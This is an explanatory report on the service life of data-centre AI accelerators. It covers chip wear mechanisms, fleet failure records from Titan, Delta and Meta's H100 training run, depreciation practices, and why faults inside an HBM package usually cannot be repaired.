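# How long older AI accelerators can be kept running: wear, repair, memory supply, power, cooling, software and regulation

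## What does an AI accelerator need in order to keep running?

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the matrix arithmetic of AI models, which consists of enormous numbers of multiplications and additions that can be done in parallel. Most accelerators in data centres are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for drawing images, and the American company NVIDIA sells most of them. Google designs its own type, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Operators use accelerators for training, which sets a model's parameters in a long run across many chips, and for inference, which uses the finished model to answer requests. NVIDIA releases a new generation, a family of chips that share one design, every year or two, but the older chips stay in their servers. How long they stay there affects how soon companies must buy replacements and how much computing power would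 escape a government rule that applied only to new chips.

Published estimates of how long AI accelerators last vary widely. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* spread an estimate of one to three years for heavily used data-centre GPUs, attributed to an unnamed architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose identity the editors could not verify. Tully (2026), in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*, reported an investment manager's view that the hardware can be worthless in as little as three years. Yet operators rent out NVIDIA's A100, launched in 2020, under contracts that run as late as 2029. Ma (2025), in *What happens to old AI chips*, cited the research firm Alpine Macro's claim that Google still runs seven- to eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation. IBM and Google still rent out the P100, a chip from 2016, according to *Understanding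 GPU lifecycle*, an undated post by WhiteFiber, which sells GPU computing.

Some of these people are probably wrong, but they are also talking about different things. A chip can work perfectly and still lose money, or earn money long after its maker has stopped updating its software. Knowing what the chip consists of and what it needs from its surroundings helps explain why.

### From the die to the hall

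The processor die, at the centre of the accelerator, is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside it, each made of memory dies wired together vertically. The memory holds the model's parameters, which the processor has to read repeatedly, so an accelerator with fast arithmetic and slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data. Memory capacity also limits which models fit on an old accelerator.

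The die and the HBM stacks share one sealed assembly, the package. Mounting them on a common base in the factory is called advanced packaging, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC calls its version CoWoS. NVIDIA adopted CoWoS for the P100, whose datasheet lists 16 GB of "CoWoS HBM2". The previous generation's K80 had 48 separate chips of ordinary graphics memory, GDDR5, soldered around its two processors, according to the board's specification, NVIDIA's *Tesla K80 GPU Accelerator* (2015). A technician with the right equipment could in principle replace one of those chips. Newer accelerators have their memory inside the package. Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on supercomputing hardware, counts eight stacks on the B200 of the Blackwell generation. The newest generation, Rubin, also has eight, each twelve dies high, according to *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a page by the GPU seller CUDO Compute.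 A Rubin package therefore contains 96 memory dies, and replacing any one of them requires replacing the whole package.

The package sits on a board, along with the circuits that convert incoming electricity to the low voltage the silicon needs. Some boards are add-in cards that plug into a standard PCI Express slot, as in a desktop computer. Others are modules, which NVIDIA calls SXM, that mount on a special baseboard and connect to each other over NVIDIA's own fast links. Microway's *NVIDIA Tesla P100 NVLink 16GB GPU Accelerator (Pascal GP100 SXM2) Up Close* identifies the P100 as the point where NVIDIA moved its top chips away from the card format. The shape matters a good deal for keeping old hardware running. A card fits many servers, but a module needs a matching baseboard, so if the baseboard fails, its working modules need another of the same kind. NVIDIA sometimes keeps modules compatible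 across products. Lockwood notes that the 80 GB version of the A100 fits in place of the 40 GB version, and that NVIDIA meant the lower-power Blackwell B100 to go into servers built for the H100 without new power or cooling design.

Most data-centre boards have no fan. The K80, which is specified to operate at 0 to 45 °C, relies on the server to push air through its passive heat sink, a block of metal fins. The P100 and A100 cards are cooled the same way. A board like this would soon overheat if it were run on a desk outside its server.

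An accelerator also needs several layers of software. Firmware is code stored on the board that starts the chip and manages its basic functions. The driver is a program on the host computer that other software uses to communicate with the chip. On the K80, the driver also raises the clock speed whenever the temperature allows, until the board reaches its 300 W limit. Above the driver are libraries such as CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs, and above those are the frameworks people use to write AI models. An old chip needs a version of each layer that still supports it and works with the other layers.

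A typical server has eight modules on a baseboard, along with ordinary processors (CPUs), fans, power supplies and network cards. Most of the parts that a data-centre technician can replace in minutes are at the server level. Gassmann and Ellis describe repair and reuse of such hardware as routine at Google in *What we've learned in 10 years of data center circularity*. The room must also meet the server's requirements. For its eight-GPU A100 server, NVIDIA (2020) specifies air between 5 and 30 °C, a narrower range than the K80 board tolerated.

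The next level up is the rack, which for a long time was little more than a metal cabinet with power strips. In the Blackwell generation, NVIDIA began selling whole racks as single machines. Exxact's *NVIDIA Blackwell Deployments* describes the GB200 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack that links 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The vendor lists 2,700 W for each unit of two GPUs and one CPU, so the rack's 36 units can draw 97,200 W, not counting switches and pumps. An operator can install one in place of older servers only if the hall can supply that power and remove the heat.

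Finally, the data hall supplies electricity through transformers and backup systems and removes heat with chilled air or a liquid loop. It usually outlasts several generations of chips, and old and new chips have to share its limited power and cooling.

### Power, energy and overhead

A watt (W) is a rate of energy use, one joule per second. A kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on electricity bills, is the energy a 1,000 W device uses in an hour. Utilities and data-centre builders plan in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total power divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment, so at a PUE of 1.3 every watt of computing requires another 0.3 W for cooling, conversion losses and lighting.

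A chip rated at 300 W that runs at full power all year uses 0.3 kW × 8,760 hours = 2,628 kWh. At a PUE of 1.3, the site uses 3,416 kWh to run it. These figures exclude the CPUs, fans and network cards in the same server.

An accelerator's power rating is its maximum draw, and its actual draw depends on the workload. The cloud provider Vultr's *Hardware Overview* gives about 140 W for an idle B200 and up to 1,000 W under load.

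### The generations

The table below lists NVIDIA's main data-centre accelerators from the K80 to Rubin. The launch year is the year NVIDIA announced the chip, and several chips were first delivered in large numbers the year after. Where a chip comes as both a card and a module, the figures are for the module, which runs at higher power.

| Chip (generation) | Launch | Maximum power | Memory | Usual cooling |
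|---|---|---|---|---|
| K80 (Kepler) | 2014 | 300 W for two GPUs | 24 GB GDDR5, no HBM | Air |
| P100 (Pascal) | 2016 | 300 W | 16 GB HBM2 | Air |
| V100 (Volta) | 2017 | 300 W | 16 or 32 GB HBM2 | Air |
| A100 (Ampere) | 2020 | 400 W | 40 GB HBM2 or 80 GB HBM2e | Air |
| H100 (Hopper) | 2022 | 700 W | 80 GB HBM3 | Mostly air |
| H200 (Hopper) | 2023 | 700 W | 141 GB HBM3e | Mostly air |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2024 | 1,000 W | 180 GB HBM3e | Air or liquid |
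| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 2025 | 1,100 W | 288 GB HBM3e | Air or liquid |
| Rubin | 2026 | 2,300 W (seller's figure) | 288 GB HBM4 | Liquid |

The rows down to the H200 use NVIDIA's own documents: the K80 specification, the P100 datasheet, the datasheets for the V100 (NVIDIA, 2019), A100 (NVIDIA, 2021) and H200 (NVIDIA, 2023), and the H100 product page. That page omits the H100 module's memory type, which comes from a reseller's list, HPCTech's *NVIDIA Tensor Core GPU Series*. The Blackwell figures come from two server makers, in Lenovo's *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX B200 180GB 1000W GPU* and Supermicro's *NVIDIA Blackwell Solutions*. Supermicro gives 2.3 TB of memory for eight B300s, or about 288 GB each. Blackwell chips also vary by the machine they go into, and Lockwood gives 186 GB and a maximum of 1,200 W for the top version.

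The Rubin wattage is the least certain number here. NVIDIA's page for the Vera Rubin rack gives memory, a coolant inlet temperature of 45 °C and a count of 40,000 GPUs for a 100 MW site, but no power per GPU. Such a site would have 2,500 W per GPU for everything, including CPUs, switches and cooling. If each Rubin drew CUDO Compute's figure of 2,300 W around the clock, only 200 W per GPU would remain for the rest, which seems too little. The 40,000-GPU count is probably based on operators running the chips below their maximum power.

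Air cooling is still used even for high-power accelerators. Supermicro offers an air-cooled server for eight 1,100 W B300s, and NVIDIA describes its own eight-GPU H100 and B200 servers as air-cooled. The 72-GPU racks, however, require liquid cooling.

### Four lifetimes

Physical life is the time until a chip fails and nobody can return it to service. It differs from chip to chip, so for a fleet it is best described by the share of chips still working at each age. The K80 specification lists a mean time between failures of 151,377 hours in a controlled environment at 35 °C. This means that among 17 boards running continuously, one should fail per year on average (151,377 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 17.3), not that each board lasts 17 years. The figure assumes a constant failure rate, so it doesn't show the effect of wear in old age. Manufacturers commonly derive such figures from component data, and field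 records are better evidence where they exist.

Supported life is the time during which the vendor and the main software libraries still issue updates for the chip. The vendor and the library developers decide when to end support for a whole generation of chips, and support can end in different years for different software layers. A vendor can also sell support for a fixed term. NVIDIA, for example, includes a five-year subscription to its enterprise AI software with one card version of the H100.

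Economic life is the time during which running the chip earns more than the best other use of its power and space. It depends on performance per watt, the useful output per unit of electrical power, and on whether the site has reached its power cap, the fixed limit on the electricity it can draw. Identical chips run by different operators can therefore reach the end of their economic lives years apart.

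Accounting life is the period over which a company spreads the cost of its hardware. A server that cost $300,000 adds $50,000 a year to expenses over six years and $100,000 a year over three, so a longer accounting life raises the profits a company reports now. Companies can revise it without changing the hardware. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) reports that Amazon extended the accounting life of its servers from three years to four in January 2020. Data Center Frontier's *Sturdier Servers* reports that Amazon's cloud division raised its estimate two years in a row, citing improvements in hardware, software and data-centre design. The investor Michael Burry thinks the large technology companies have extended accounting lives too far. Ma reported his estimate that they will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

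The opposing claims are about different kinds of life. The Alphabet architect's one to three years refers to physical life, Tully's three years to economic life, and Burry's complaint to accounting life. Alpine Macro's old TPUs count against the first two claims, at least for Google, since a chip at full utilisation is both working and worth running. But these are only the chips that survived, and the note, as Ma reports it, doesn't give the number that failed.

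The V100 shows how far apart the four dates can be. Suppose a company with Amazon's policy put a V100 server into service in January 2018. Under the three-year schedule, its accounting life would have ended in January 2021, and the 2020 change extended that to January 2022. Its supported life began to end in 2025, when NVIDIA dropped the Volta generation from new versions of CUDA, though older versions still run on it.

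Datasheets allow a rough estimate of economic life. The V100 module delivers up to 125 trillion operations per second (TFLOPS) in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI work, at 300 W, or 0.42 TFLOPS per watt. The A100 delivers 312 TFLOPS at 400 W, or 0.78 per watt. An operator at its power cap, able to buy A100s and with enough work to fill them, could get nearly twice the arithmetic from the same electricity, so its V100s may have reached the end of their economic life as early as 2020. The B200, at 2,250 TFLOPS and 1,000 W, is more than five times as efficient as the V100. An operator with spare power and small models has much less reason to replace its V100s. It can also make them more efficient by running them more slowly. NVIDIA claims up to 80 percent of the V100's performance at half the power, or up to 100 TFLOPS at 150 W, which is 0.67 per watt.

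No set date marks the end of the V100's physical life. If its boards failed at the constant rate NVIDIA calculated for the K80, about 59 percent of those that started work in 2017 would still be running in 2026 without repair (e^(−9 × 8,760 ÷ 151,377) ≈ 0.59). The K80 is an older board with no HBM, so the V100's true figure could be better or much worse.

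## Do the chips wear out, and how fast?

The estimate that 59 percent of V100s would still work after nine years assumes a constant failure rate. That rate can't hold forever, because transistors and the wires between them deteriorate with use. The hardware's physical life depends on when this deterioration starts to disable chips in large numbers, and whether some other part of the board fails first. Physics explains how the wear depends on heat, voltage and current, but estimating its timing requires records from fleets that have run for years, and few operators have published any.

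### Wear inside the silicon

A transistor works as a switch. The voltage on one electrode, the gate, controls whether current can flow through a channel beneath it. An insulating layer at most a few nanometres thick separates the gate from the channel.

During use, the gate voltage and the chip's heat break some chemical bonds where the insulator meets the channel, and the resulting defects trap charge. Engineers call this bias temperature instability. The trapped charge works against the gate voltage, so the transistor switches more slowly. Some of the charge escapes when the voltage is removed, so a chip with idle periods recovers a little. The slowdown grows fastest at first. In a common model, it grows with roughly the sixth root of time, so the slowdown reached after one month doubles by month 64.

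Chipmakers leave a margin for this drift by setting the clock slightly slower than a new chip could run, or the voltage slightly higher than it needs. Once the drift exceeds the margin, the slowest circuits no longer finish their work within a clock cycle and the chip makes errors. An operator can often get such a chip working again by lowering its clock speed, at the expense of some performance.

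Breakdown of the gate insulator is harder to tolerate. A small current always leaks through the insulator and creates defects at random places in it. Eventually enough defects line up to form a conducting path from the gate to the channel. Current through this path widens it, and the transistor stops working as a switch. The time to breakdown falls very steeply as voltage rises, so raising the voltage to make up for slow transistors also brings breakdown closer.

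The metal wires wear by electromigration. Electrons moving through a wire collide with its atoms and push a few of them along in the direction of the flow. Where more atoms leave than arrive, a void grows until the wire's resistance climbs or the wire breaks. Where more arrive than leave, surplus metal piles up and can touch a neighbouring wire. The Motorola engineer James Black described the timing in 1969 with an equation that reliability engineers still use:

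median life = A × J^(−n) × e^(Ea ÷ kT)

J is the current density, A is a constant for the particular wire, and n is usually between 1 and 2. Halving the current density therefore makes the wire last two to four times as long. The last factor depends on temperature.

Running a chip at a lower voltage and clock speed slows all of these processes because it also reduces the current and the heat. Repeated heating and cooling does a different kind of damage by cracking solder joints and bonds in the package. A chip that stays at one temperature mostly avoids this damage.

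### What ten degrees costs

The temperature factor in Black's equation comes from the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius, who showed in 1889 how chemical reactions speed up with heat. For a wear process at two temperatures, the ratio of the speeds is

acceleration = e^[(Ea ÷ k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

T₁ and T₂ are the lower and higher temperatures in kelvin. Ea, the activation energy, is the energy an atom needs for one step of the process, in electronvolts (eV). Reliability engineers often use 0.7 eV for Ea when they have no better figure. k is Boltzmann's constant, 0.00008617 eV per kelvin.

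Suppose a chip's silicon runs at 70 °C (343.15 K) instead of 60 °C (333.15 K). Then Ea ÷ k = 0.7 ÷ 0.00008617 ≈ 8,123, and 1/T₁ − 1/T₂ ≈ 0.0000875. Their product is 0.711, and e^0.711 ≈ 2.04, so a part that would last 20 years at 60 °C lasts a little under ten at 70 °C.

The rule of thumb that a 10°C rise halves a component's life comes from the Arrhenius equation, but the effect depends heavily on the activation energy. That rise speeds up wear by only 36 percent at 0.3 eV and by about 150 percent at 0.9 eV. The equation also covers only one wear process at a time, so it can't give the life of a whole board.

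Manufacturers use the relation between temperature and wear to simulate years of aging in weeks. A common qualification test runs chips for 1,000 hours at 125 °C. Assuming an activation energy of 0.7 eV, that ages them as much as about 53,000 hours at 60 °C, or six years. The tests usually raise the voltage too, which ages the chips further. They are good at detecting a bad manufacturing process, but testing a few hundred chips in an oven can't reveal a fault that appears in one board in fifty after four years in a rack.

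### Early failures, steady years and wear-out

The failure rate of many kinds of hardware follows a bathtub-shaped curve as the hardware ages. It starts high because some units have manufacturing defects that show up within a few weeks of use. It then falls to a low, roughly flat level, where failures have varied causes and depend little on age. Late in life, it rises again as the surviving units wear out around the same time.

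Engineers often describe these phases with the Weibull distribution, whose failure rate at age t is

h(t) = (β ÷ η) × (t ÷ η)^(β − 1)

η sets the time scale and β sets the shape. The rate falls with age if β is below 1, stays constant if β is 1, and rises if β is above 1. The constant rate behind the K80's 151,377 hours between failures is the case β = 1.

Forecasts based on young chips depend heavily on the shape parameter, β. If a fleet has lost 2 percent of its chips after two years and β is 1, it will have lost about 8 percent after eight years. If β is 4, a strong wear-out pattern, it will have lost 99 percent. Two years of good results are compatible with either outcome, so a fleet's age when its records stop matters as much as its size.

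The best recent records come from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois's National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA). In *Story of Two GPUs*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) found that Delta's GPUs together logged a serious error every 0.15 hours during initial testing, while staff were replacing bad hardware and fixing software. In regular service the interval lengthened to 1.4 hours, and the rate then varied from month to month with no clear trend. They compare this pattern to the bathtub curve, but their A100 records cover only the first two and a half years of service, before the curve's final rise would appear.

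### Titan and Summit

Titan, a Cray supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, ran from 2012 to the summer of 2019, long enough to show some of that later part. It used NVIDIA's K20X, a Kepler-generation chip without HBM. Oak Ridge released the service record of every GPU, more than 30,000 in all, and Min, Hong and colleagues (2023) analysed the 19,319 installed before 2016 in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*. They counted two kinds of failure. In 3,093 GPUs the memory reported a double-bit error, meaning that the hardware detected two flipped bits in the same piece of data but could not repair them. Another 1,127 GPUs fell "off the bus", meaning that the host computer lost its connection to them. The remaining 15,099 had neither failure while in service.

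So 22 percent of these GPUs failed. None of them can have served more than about seven years, so the average failure rate was 3.1 percent a year or more (4,220 ÷ (19,319 × 7)). Off-the-bus failures were most common at an age of around 3.5 years, and memory failures had two peaks, the first at about the same age. Someone judging from the first two years alone would therefore have expected Titan's GPUs to last much longer than they did.

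According to earlier work that Min and colleagues cite, both kinds of failure were typical signs of failing resistors on the GPU board, and they often led staff to replace the GPU. This suggests that most of the GPU failures in the largest public record came from a bad part next to the processor, and that wear inside the silicon may have had little to do with them. GPUs installed from 2016 on failed in a different pattern, and very few of them had failed by the end. That also points to a fault in the older batch of boards more than to a natural lifespan.

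Temperature also affected how long the GPUs lasted. Each Titan cabinet held three stacked cages of GPUs, and cold air entered at the bottom. Goedecke's blog post *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* compares the survival curves cage by cage. In the coolest cage, more than 95 percent of GPUs survived three years. After six years, survival there was above 90 percent in the best-cooled positions and above 60 percent in the worst. GPUs in the top cage, which received air that the lower cages had already warmed, did worse. Goedecke excludes the upper cages because they were badly cooled. That is reasonable for estimating how long a GPU can last, but an estimate for a whole fleet should include its hot spots.

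The survival figures may also be somewhat too high. Titan had room for 19,200 GPUs (200 cabinets of 96) but used more than 30,000 in total, so staff must have removed at least 10,800. Only 4,220 of the older batch and a few of the newer one had failed, so several thousand GPUs must have come out with neither type of failure on record. Statisticians can account for such early removals if they are unrelated to the risk of failure. But if staff pulled the GPUs they trusted least, the remaining ones would look more reliable than the batch as a whole. Goedecke notes that the original study tried to correct for early replacement, but says he hasn't examined how.

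Titan's successor, Summit, ran more than 27,000 V100s from 2018 to 2024. Goedecke found no sign that Oak Ridge ever had to buy another 27,000, which rules out wholesale replacement but not replacement on a smaller scale. At a replacement rate of 5 percent a year, Summit would have needed about 1,350 spare GPUs a year, and nobody outside the laboratory would have noticed. Uncorrectable memory errors on the V100 were disruptive even when the chip was fine afterwards. Cui and colleagues note that such an error stopped the user's job at once and left the GPU unusable until it was reset.

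### Errors and replacements on Delta

An error is a fault that the driver writes to a log, and a reset often clears it. A replacement means a technician physically removed the part. Delta's records include both, for 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days, ending in March 2025. That is 1,099 GPU-years for the A100s (448 × 895 ÷ 365) and 243 for the H100s (608 × 146 ÷ 365). The table gives the counts from *Story of Two GPUs*, with the rate per 100 GPU-years in brackets.

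| Event | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| All serious errors | 14,821 (1,349) | 1,821 (749) |
| Memory-management errors | 8,863 (807) | 1,737 (714) |
| Errors in the GPU's system processor | 3,857 (351) | 3 (1.2) |
| Errors on NVLink, the connection between GPUs | 1,922 (175) | 0 |
| Uncorrectable memory errors | 34 (3.1) | 24 (9.9) |
| Failed attempts to replace a bad memory row | 0 | 8 (3.3) |
| GPUs physically replaced | 4 (0.36) | 2 (0.82) |

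Most of the errors had little to do with ageing. Memory-management errors occur when a program tries to access an address that doesn't exist, and bugs in users' own code can cause them. The system processor, a small helper chip that takes over work from the driver, had such buggy firmware on the A100 that Amazon's cloud division recommends switching it off for stability. On the H100 it produced almost no errors, which Cui and colleagues attribute partly to better drivers.

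The annual replacement rates were 0.36 percent for the A100 and 0.82 percent for the H100. Staff replaced four A100s, one for every 3,700 serious errors, and two H100s. The A100s had stopped booting. The H100s had uncorrectable memory errors and could no longer substitute spare memory for the bad parts.

These rates are very low, but they are based on only six replacements. Assuming that replacements occur independently at a constant rate, the 95 percent range for the true rate is 0.1 to 0.9 percent a year for the A100 and 0.1 to 3.0 percent for the H100. The A100 range lies almost entirely within the H100 range. If both chips had the same replacement rate, there would still be about a 30 percent chance that at least two of the six replacements were H100s. The Delta data therefore don't show that H100s fail more often than A100s.

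The counts also leave out the testing period, when defective parts in a new machine are found and removed. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, covered that period and included 400 A40s, a cheaper GPU of the same generation as the A100. Six of the 848 GPUs had double-bit memory errors and four had row replacements that failed, mostly during testing. The researchers think staff probably removed these GPUs. Early losses may therefore have roughly equaled all the A100 replacements in the following two and a half years.

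The earlier version also contains the much-repeated finding that GPU memory is over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU. A server ran for an average of 26,093 hours between memory errors and 800 hours between errors in the other hardware. But this comparison leaves out 38,905 "uncontained" memory errors, in which the GPU failed to isolate the damage. These made up 61 percent of all errors in the study, and one faulty GPU produced 99 percent of them. With them included, a server would average 108 hours between memory errors, and memory would look seven times less reliable than the rest of the GPU.

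Excluding a single broken chip makes sense when describing a typical chip, but not when asking how long chips last, because the answer depends on the ones that break. In addition, more than half of the "other hardware" errors were NVLink errors, and Delta's engineers considered most NVLink errors harmless. The ratio therefore compares two kinds of log entry and can't show which part ends a GPU's life first. The published version of the study no longer makes the claim and instead emphasises the weakness of the H100's memory.

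### Spare rows

Uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per GPU on Delta's H100s as on its A100s. Most of the difference comes from memory size, since these H100s have 96 GB of HBM, 2.4 times as much as the A100s' 40 GB. Per gigabyte, errors were about a third more frequent on the H100s. Cui and colleagues suggest that the H100 memory's lower signalling voltage makes bits easier to flip and that its taller stacks are harder to cool, but they did not test either explanation.

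A GPU stores its memory with extra check bits that let it correct any single flipped bit and detect two. When it detects an error it can't correct, or repeated errors in the same place, it can stop using the affected row, a line of memory cells that the chip reads together. First, the GPU marks the row as bad and tries to limit the damage by ending only the programs that were using that memory. The driver then blocks the surrounding page of memory so that no other program receives it. At the next reset, the hardware redirects the bad row's address to a spare row, which restores the GPU's full capacity. According to NVIDIA, this remapping lasts for the rest of the GPU's life. Older GPUs could only retire pages, up to 64, and each retired page left a gap in the memory that software had to work around.

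The A100 and H100 can each remap up to 512 bad memory rows to spares, which is 12.8 spares per gigabyte on a 40 GB A100 and 5.3 on a 96 GB H100. When no suitable spare is left, remapping fails and the bad row stays in place.

An ordinary chip will not come near using all 512 spare rows. Delta's A100s had one uncorrectable error per 32 GPU-years, so at that rate most chips would run for ten years without using a spare. Spares matter for chips with a spreading defect, which explains the eight remapping failures on the H100s better than a general shortage of spares does. Cui and colleagues take the failures to mean that the chips had exhausted their spare rows, but they logged only 16 successful remappings across all 608 H100s, so no H100 can have used 512 during the study. More likely, the bad rows were close together in a part of the memory with few spares of its own, or the remapping failed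 for some other reason.

On the H100s, remapping or confinement dealt with 92 percent of uncorrectable errors and kept the GPU usable, although the job that hit the error still failed. Recovery can also take hours. In one case from November 2024, a double-bit error ended a user's job after almost 23 hours, and the server was unavailable for another 19 hours while staff emptied and reset it. If errors became more frequent as chips aged, operators would lose hours this way well before they had to discard the chips.

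### Nine percent a year

A widely quoted failure rate of 9 percent a year comes from the training of Meta's largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Lockwood, citing Meta's published figures, lists 466 interruptions over 54 days of the run, 47 of them planned. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the other 419, and HBM caused 72. Tom's Hardware calculated the 9 percent rate from these GPU and HBM failures, according to Compute Law Blog.

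The run used 16,384 GPUs for 54 days, or 16,384 × 54 ÷ 365 = 2,424 GPU-years. The 148 + 72 = 220 interruptions therefore come to 9.1 per 100 GPU-years. This rate counts interruptions of the whole run, which stops when any one GPU has a fault because all the GPUs have to work in step. An interruption counts the same whether engineers then reset the GPU, move the work to a spare server, or remove the GPU for good, and a single unreliable GPU can cause several.

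Delta's H100s had 9.9 uncorrectable memory errors per 100 GPU-years. By the same method, that would be a failure rate of about 10 percent a year, but staff replaced only 0.8 percent of the GPUs a year.

The Meta figure still gives a rough upper limit on how many GPUs died. A dead GPU would have stopped the run, so no more than about 220 can have died, apart from any that technicians removed during the 47 planned stops. That is at most 9 percent a year for H100s under heavy commercial use, and the true rate was probably well below that. The run lasted only 54 days, though, so it can't show whether failures rise steeply in the third or fourth year.

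### The unnamed architect

The claim that data-centre GPUs last one to three years would require such a rise, or a much higher rate from the start. Goedecke traced the claim from the Tom's Hardware article to a Twitter post by Tech Fund, a pseudonymous investor and former product manager. The post quoted an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Google, who thought that after a year or two of constant high utilisation "the lifespan will be three years at most".

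Goedecke suspects, without proof, that the quotation comes from Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour to answer investors' questions, because Tech Fund had posted similar screenshots from Tegus. If he is right, the architect had a reason to sound certain, and someone who knew how many GPUs Google replaces would probably have given the number. The claim also became stronger as it spread. The architect said "I think" and gave only an upper limit, but others now often cite the claim as one to two years, with three as the best case.

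If GPUs lasted three years on average and failed at a constant rate, about 250 of Delta's 448 A100s would have failed within 895 days. Staff replaced four. Delta's chips may have worn slowly because they were lightly used and kept cool. Average utilisation was 51 percent for the A100s and 41 percent for the H100s, and liquid cooling kept them at averages of 40 °C and 37 °C. By the Arrhenius formula, with an activation energy of 0.7 eV, wear at 70 °C is 9.7 times as fast as at 40 °C. Multiplying the top of the range for the A100's annual failure rate, 0.9 percent, by that factor gives 9 percent a year. This estimate is pessimistic because it treats every failure as heat-driven wear, yet it would still leave about three quarters of the chips working after three years.

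This test would miss a sudden wave of wear-out in the third year, which only older fleets can rule out. GPUs in Titan's coolest cage had a 95 percent survival rate at that age. Goedecke reports that in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud division said it had never retired an A100 server, though technicians may have swapped GPUs inside those servers. Ornn Compute's *On GPU Depreciation* relays Microsoft's plans to retire the K80, P100 and P40 machines in its Azure cloud in August and September 2023, seven to nine years after the chips came out, and its V100 machines in September 2025, about seven and a half years after the V100 came out. Microsoft installed the chips some time after launch and may have replaced many of them, so these periods are upper limits on how long any individual chip worked.

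Goedecke also cites an anonymous commenter on the forum Hacker News, whose university cluster lost less than 20 percent of its GPUs in six years. That would be at most 3.7 percent a year, close to Titan's average. However, the commenter is no more reliable a source than the architect.

Chips up to the A100 can very likely last longer than three years. Those in service longest already have, and younger fleets have had far too few failures for three years to be the limit. This is less certain for the H100 and its successors.

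### Missing records

No operator appears to have published several years of replacement records for chips rated at 700 W or more. Delta's 608 H100s come closest among the fleets described here, with a record of 146 days. They are an unusual version, NVIDIA's GH200, which joins the GPU to a CPU in a single unit, and Cui and colleagues caution that ordinary H100s may behave differently. Delta's users are university researchers, and 74 percent of their jobs ran on a single GPU. A company that trains a large model keeps thousands of GPUs near full power for weeks at a time, and one that serves customers may run them hard by day and lightly at night. Outsiders cannot tell from Delta's record how much harder either pattern is on the hardware.

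We can't work out a failure rate from the old chips still in service, such as Google's TPUs or rented A100s, because the chips that failed aren't among them. To estimate the rate for the A100, we would need to know how many an operator installed in 2020 and how many it has replaced since. Cloud companies have these figures but have commercial reasons to keep them private, because the figures affect depreciation, warranty negotiations with NVIDIA and what customers will pay for older machines.

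Researchers who study GPU lifetimes therefore still rely on Titan. *SSH-Net* (Min, Wang and Chen, 2026) used Titan's data to test a neural network for predicting GPU failures, seven years after Oak Ridge switched the machine off. Titan's GPUs drew less than half the power of an H100. Even if companies share better data, the chips' launch dates mean that no fleet of H100s can have a six-year record before 2028, and no fleet of B200s before 2030.

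## Can a failed accelerator be repaired?

Delta's staff removed six GPUs for good, but a GPU taken out of its server can sometimes be repaired, depending largely on where the fault is. Technicians can fix or swap nearly everything around the package, including fans, power circuits, connectors and cooling plates. A fault inside the package, such as one dead memory stack, usually ruins the whole accelerator because of how manufacturers assemble the package.

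### Building a package

TSMC makes the processor dies for NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, and memory companies make the HBM stacks. The makers test these parts before assembly because a bad part makes the good ones joined to it unusable.

The parts are mounted on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon that carries the wiring between them. *ATMPlace* (2025), a study of how to arrange chips inside a package, describes the usual structure. The dies sit on microbumps, tiny solder joints that connect them to the interposer, and epoxy fills the gaps between the dies and around the joints. Vertical connections through the interposer lead to larger bumps on its underside, which join it to the substrate, a board of resin and copper. In CoWoS, short for chip on wafer on substrate, TSMC bonds the dies to a whole wafer of interposers, then cuts up the wafer and mounts the pieces on substrates.

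Outside firms such as Amkor often do the last steps and add the protective casing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*. Nearly all of NVIDIA's chips then go to the Taiwanese company KYEC for testing. A Blackwell package reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as a Hopper one.

Some packages fail at the factory. *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* (2026) modelled a large GPU package and a version with twice as many parts on its interposer. In the model, 88.6 percent of the smaller packages survived assembly, compared with 78.6 percent of the larger ones. These figures fit a rule in which each part bonds successfully 99 percent of the time, with 12 parts in the smaller package (0.99^12 ≈ 0.886) and 24 in the larger (0.99^24 ≈ 0.786). Under that rule, if one part bonds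 badly, the manufacturer loses the whole package, including the 11 or 23 good parts.

### Why one dead stack condemns the rest

Repair shops routinely replace chips soldered directly to a circuit board, where the joints are typically 500 to 1,000 micrometres apart. Microbumps are only 30 to 60 micrometres apart, according to *HexaMesh* (2022), another study of chip arrangements. At a spacing of 50 micrometres, a square millimetre holds 400 joints, compared with one to four on a board.

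To replace an HBM stack, a workshop would have to melt thousands of solder joints without disturbing the neighbouring dies. It would also have to remove the epoxy around them, which hardens permanently and doesn't melt with the solder. It would then need an unused stack of the right type and a way to align it precisely. Nobody outside a packaging factory is likely to manage this, and a factory has little reason to try it on a used chip.

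The processor can work without a full set of memory stacks. NVIDIA has sold the H100 with five active 16 GB stacks, for 80 GB, and with six, for 96 GB, but it sets that number when it makes the chip. A workshop would probably need firmware signed by NVIDIA to switch off a dead stack, and there seems to be no public account of anyone doing it. The GPU can repair smaller memory faults itself by replacing bad rows with spares.

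### Heat, bending and cracked joints

The materials in a package expand by different amounts when they warm up. Silicon grows by about 3 parts per million for each °C, and an organic substrate by about 15. If a 50 mm silicon interposer and the substrate beneath it both warm by 50 °C, the substrate widens by about 30 micrometres more than the silicon, or 15 at each edge. The epoxy spreads much of this strain, but the solder joints still flex every time the chip heats or cools, and eventually they can crack.

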